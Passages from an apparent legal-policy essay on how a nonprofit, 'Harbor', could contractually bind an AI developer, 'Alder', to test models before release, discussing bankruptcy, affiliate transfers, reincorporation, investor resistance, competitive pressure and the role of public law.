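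The case was unusual in two ways. The buyer was a county with its own legal duty to care for the poor, and state law did not let the attorney general review a sale to a public body. The attorney general's office had told the court in writing that it "does not object" to the sale. Its lawyers later said they had meant something else, but the judge held them to what they had written. The case shows how easily a state can give up a right by accident.

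But the judge's reasoning could apply to Harbor. He held that a bankruptcy sale can remove obligations that "are connected to, or arise from, the property being sold", a definition he took from the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. A promise to test Alder's models before releasing them might fit that definition. The sale would still need a legal ground for overriding Harbor's rights, and Harbor could oppose it by arguing that no sum of money could replace the tests.

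Harbor could secure the payments it is due by taking a lien on Alder's models, which works like a mortgage. The lien would put Harbor ahead of ordinary creditors, though Alder's lenders would want that priority for themselves. Harbor could also ask the judge to approve only a buyer that accepts the testing requirement. The state has more power than Harbor here, because bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a government from enforcing public safety laws.

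A company that is not in financial trouble could not easily use bankruptcy just to escape the contract, because a court can dismiss its case. Prospect, however, was in financial trouble. In April 2025 a federal judge approved its plan to close the last two Crozer hospitals, according to Axios' *Crozer Health closure leaves major health care gap in Philly suburbs* (2025). At the time, the foundation's right to refuse a closure still had 14 months to run.

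### Moving the models to an affiliate

A solvent Alder might instead move its models to an affiliate (a company with the same owners) that has promised Harbor nothing. The ban on transfers makes the move a breach, but an engineer could copy the models before Harbor heard about it. Harbor should therefore get Alder's existing affiliates, and its parent company if it has one, to sign the contract at the start, so that Harbor could sue whichever of them had the models.

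The contract has to cover every way Alder could get out of its promise to Harbor. In 2024 a Delaware judge let The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, move its incorporation to Nevada by a simple majority vote. According to Variant, the company's charter had a two-thirds voting rule, but the rule did not mention leaving the state. If Alder moved its incorporation out of Delaware, it could argue that Delaware's statute no longer protected its promise to Harbor. The contract should require Harbor's consent before Alder reincorporates in another state.

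Harbor has much less control over people. In 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI company and public benefit corporation, leaving few people to carry out its mission. The ban on transfers would stop Alder's staff from taking its models and code with them, but not from building new models elsewhere. Harbor could ask the founders to promise to test those too, but California courts might refuse to enforce that promise because the state generally voids contracts that restrict people's work in their field.

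### Whether investors would stay away

Venture capital funds usually want some control over when a startup is sold and to whom. Weiss argues that these funds will pay less for their shares if an outsider can block a sale, and that founders will hesitate to devote years to a company that outsiders could take from them. OpenAI and Anthropic could raise money on unusual terms because investors were desperate to back their founders, but most startups can't. Variant, which invests in startups, agrees that real protection for a mission makes a company harder to finance. It cites a study by Jens Dammann of all 19 public benefit corporations then trading on American markets, which found that only four required more than an ordinary vote to weaken their mission.

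Some very successful companies have nonprofit owners, including Carlsberg, Rolex, the Guardian and Hershey (Hwang and Lund 2025). According to research that Variant cites, companies owned by foundations are about as profitable as similar companies with ordinary investors, take fewer risks and survive longer. This is only a partial answer, because AI companies, unlike these examples, need to raise billions of dollars for computing power every few months.

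Harbor has much less power than the guardians Weiss describes. It cannot dismiss the founders or veto a sale of the whole company to a buyer that keeps the promise. Variant expects investors to accept a veto over a short list of actions more readily than an open-ended one. Alder would probably find it easiest to sign early, before its investors have much to lose.

### Whether the terms would age badly

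A test that is useful today might be pointless in five years. The contract could also hold back the one company careful enough to sign it while its competitors release similar models without any tests. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave a similar reason for weakening the company's safety policy, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The yearly updates deal with most of the first problem. Alder and Harbor could also limit the contract to ten years, and Harbor's purpose could let it agree to a replacement test if it is not paid to do so.

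The second problem is harder. It seems better to keep the test short and accept that Alder will sometimes lose a few weeks than to add an exception for when a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. OpenAI's safety framework has such an exception, which the company applies by its own judgment. Harbor's contract could let the laboratories decide whether it applies, but it would still apply when companies were racing each other, which is when testing matters most.

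### Whether this is a job for public law

Another objection is that voters did not choose Harbor's directors and cannot remove them. The directors could delay a model that would help doctors, and they might know less about the model than the engineers who built it.

*Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) makes a similar argument about Anthropic, which refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Gantt supports both limits but thinks elected representatives should set them.

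Voters chose neither Harbor's directors nor Alder's founders, and without Harbor the founders would make the decision alone. The contract leaves elected governments in charge, since a legislature can replace the test with its own or forbid such contracts. The laboratories, not Harbor's directors, would judge the model. Harbor would still have power over an important technology without a public mandate, which is a good reason to keep that power narrow.

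Gantt also argues that contractual limits are brittle, because a company's next board can quietly revise them. Requiring Harbor's consent makes this harder. More worryingly, he argues that private limits reduce the pressure on politicians to act. Congress passed a surveillance law in 1978 only after the public learned what the CIA and FBI were doing. Gantt writes that if the Department of Defense had accepted Anthropic's terms, nobody would have protested or held a hearing.

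Alder and Harbor could reduce this risk by publishing the contract and a summary of every test, and by agreeing that the testing requirement will end once the law imposes one at least as strict. Legislators would then have a working example to copy. But Harbor's contract can bind only companies willing to sign it, and the most reckless developers have the least reason to sign, so binding them requires public law.
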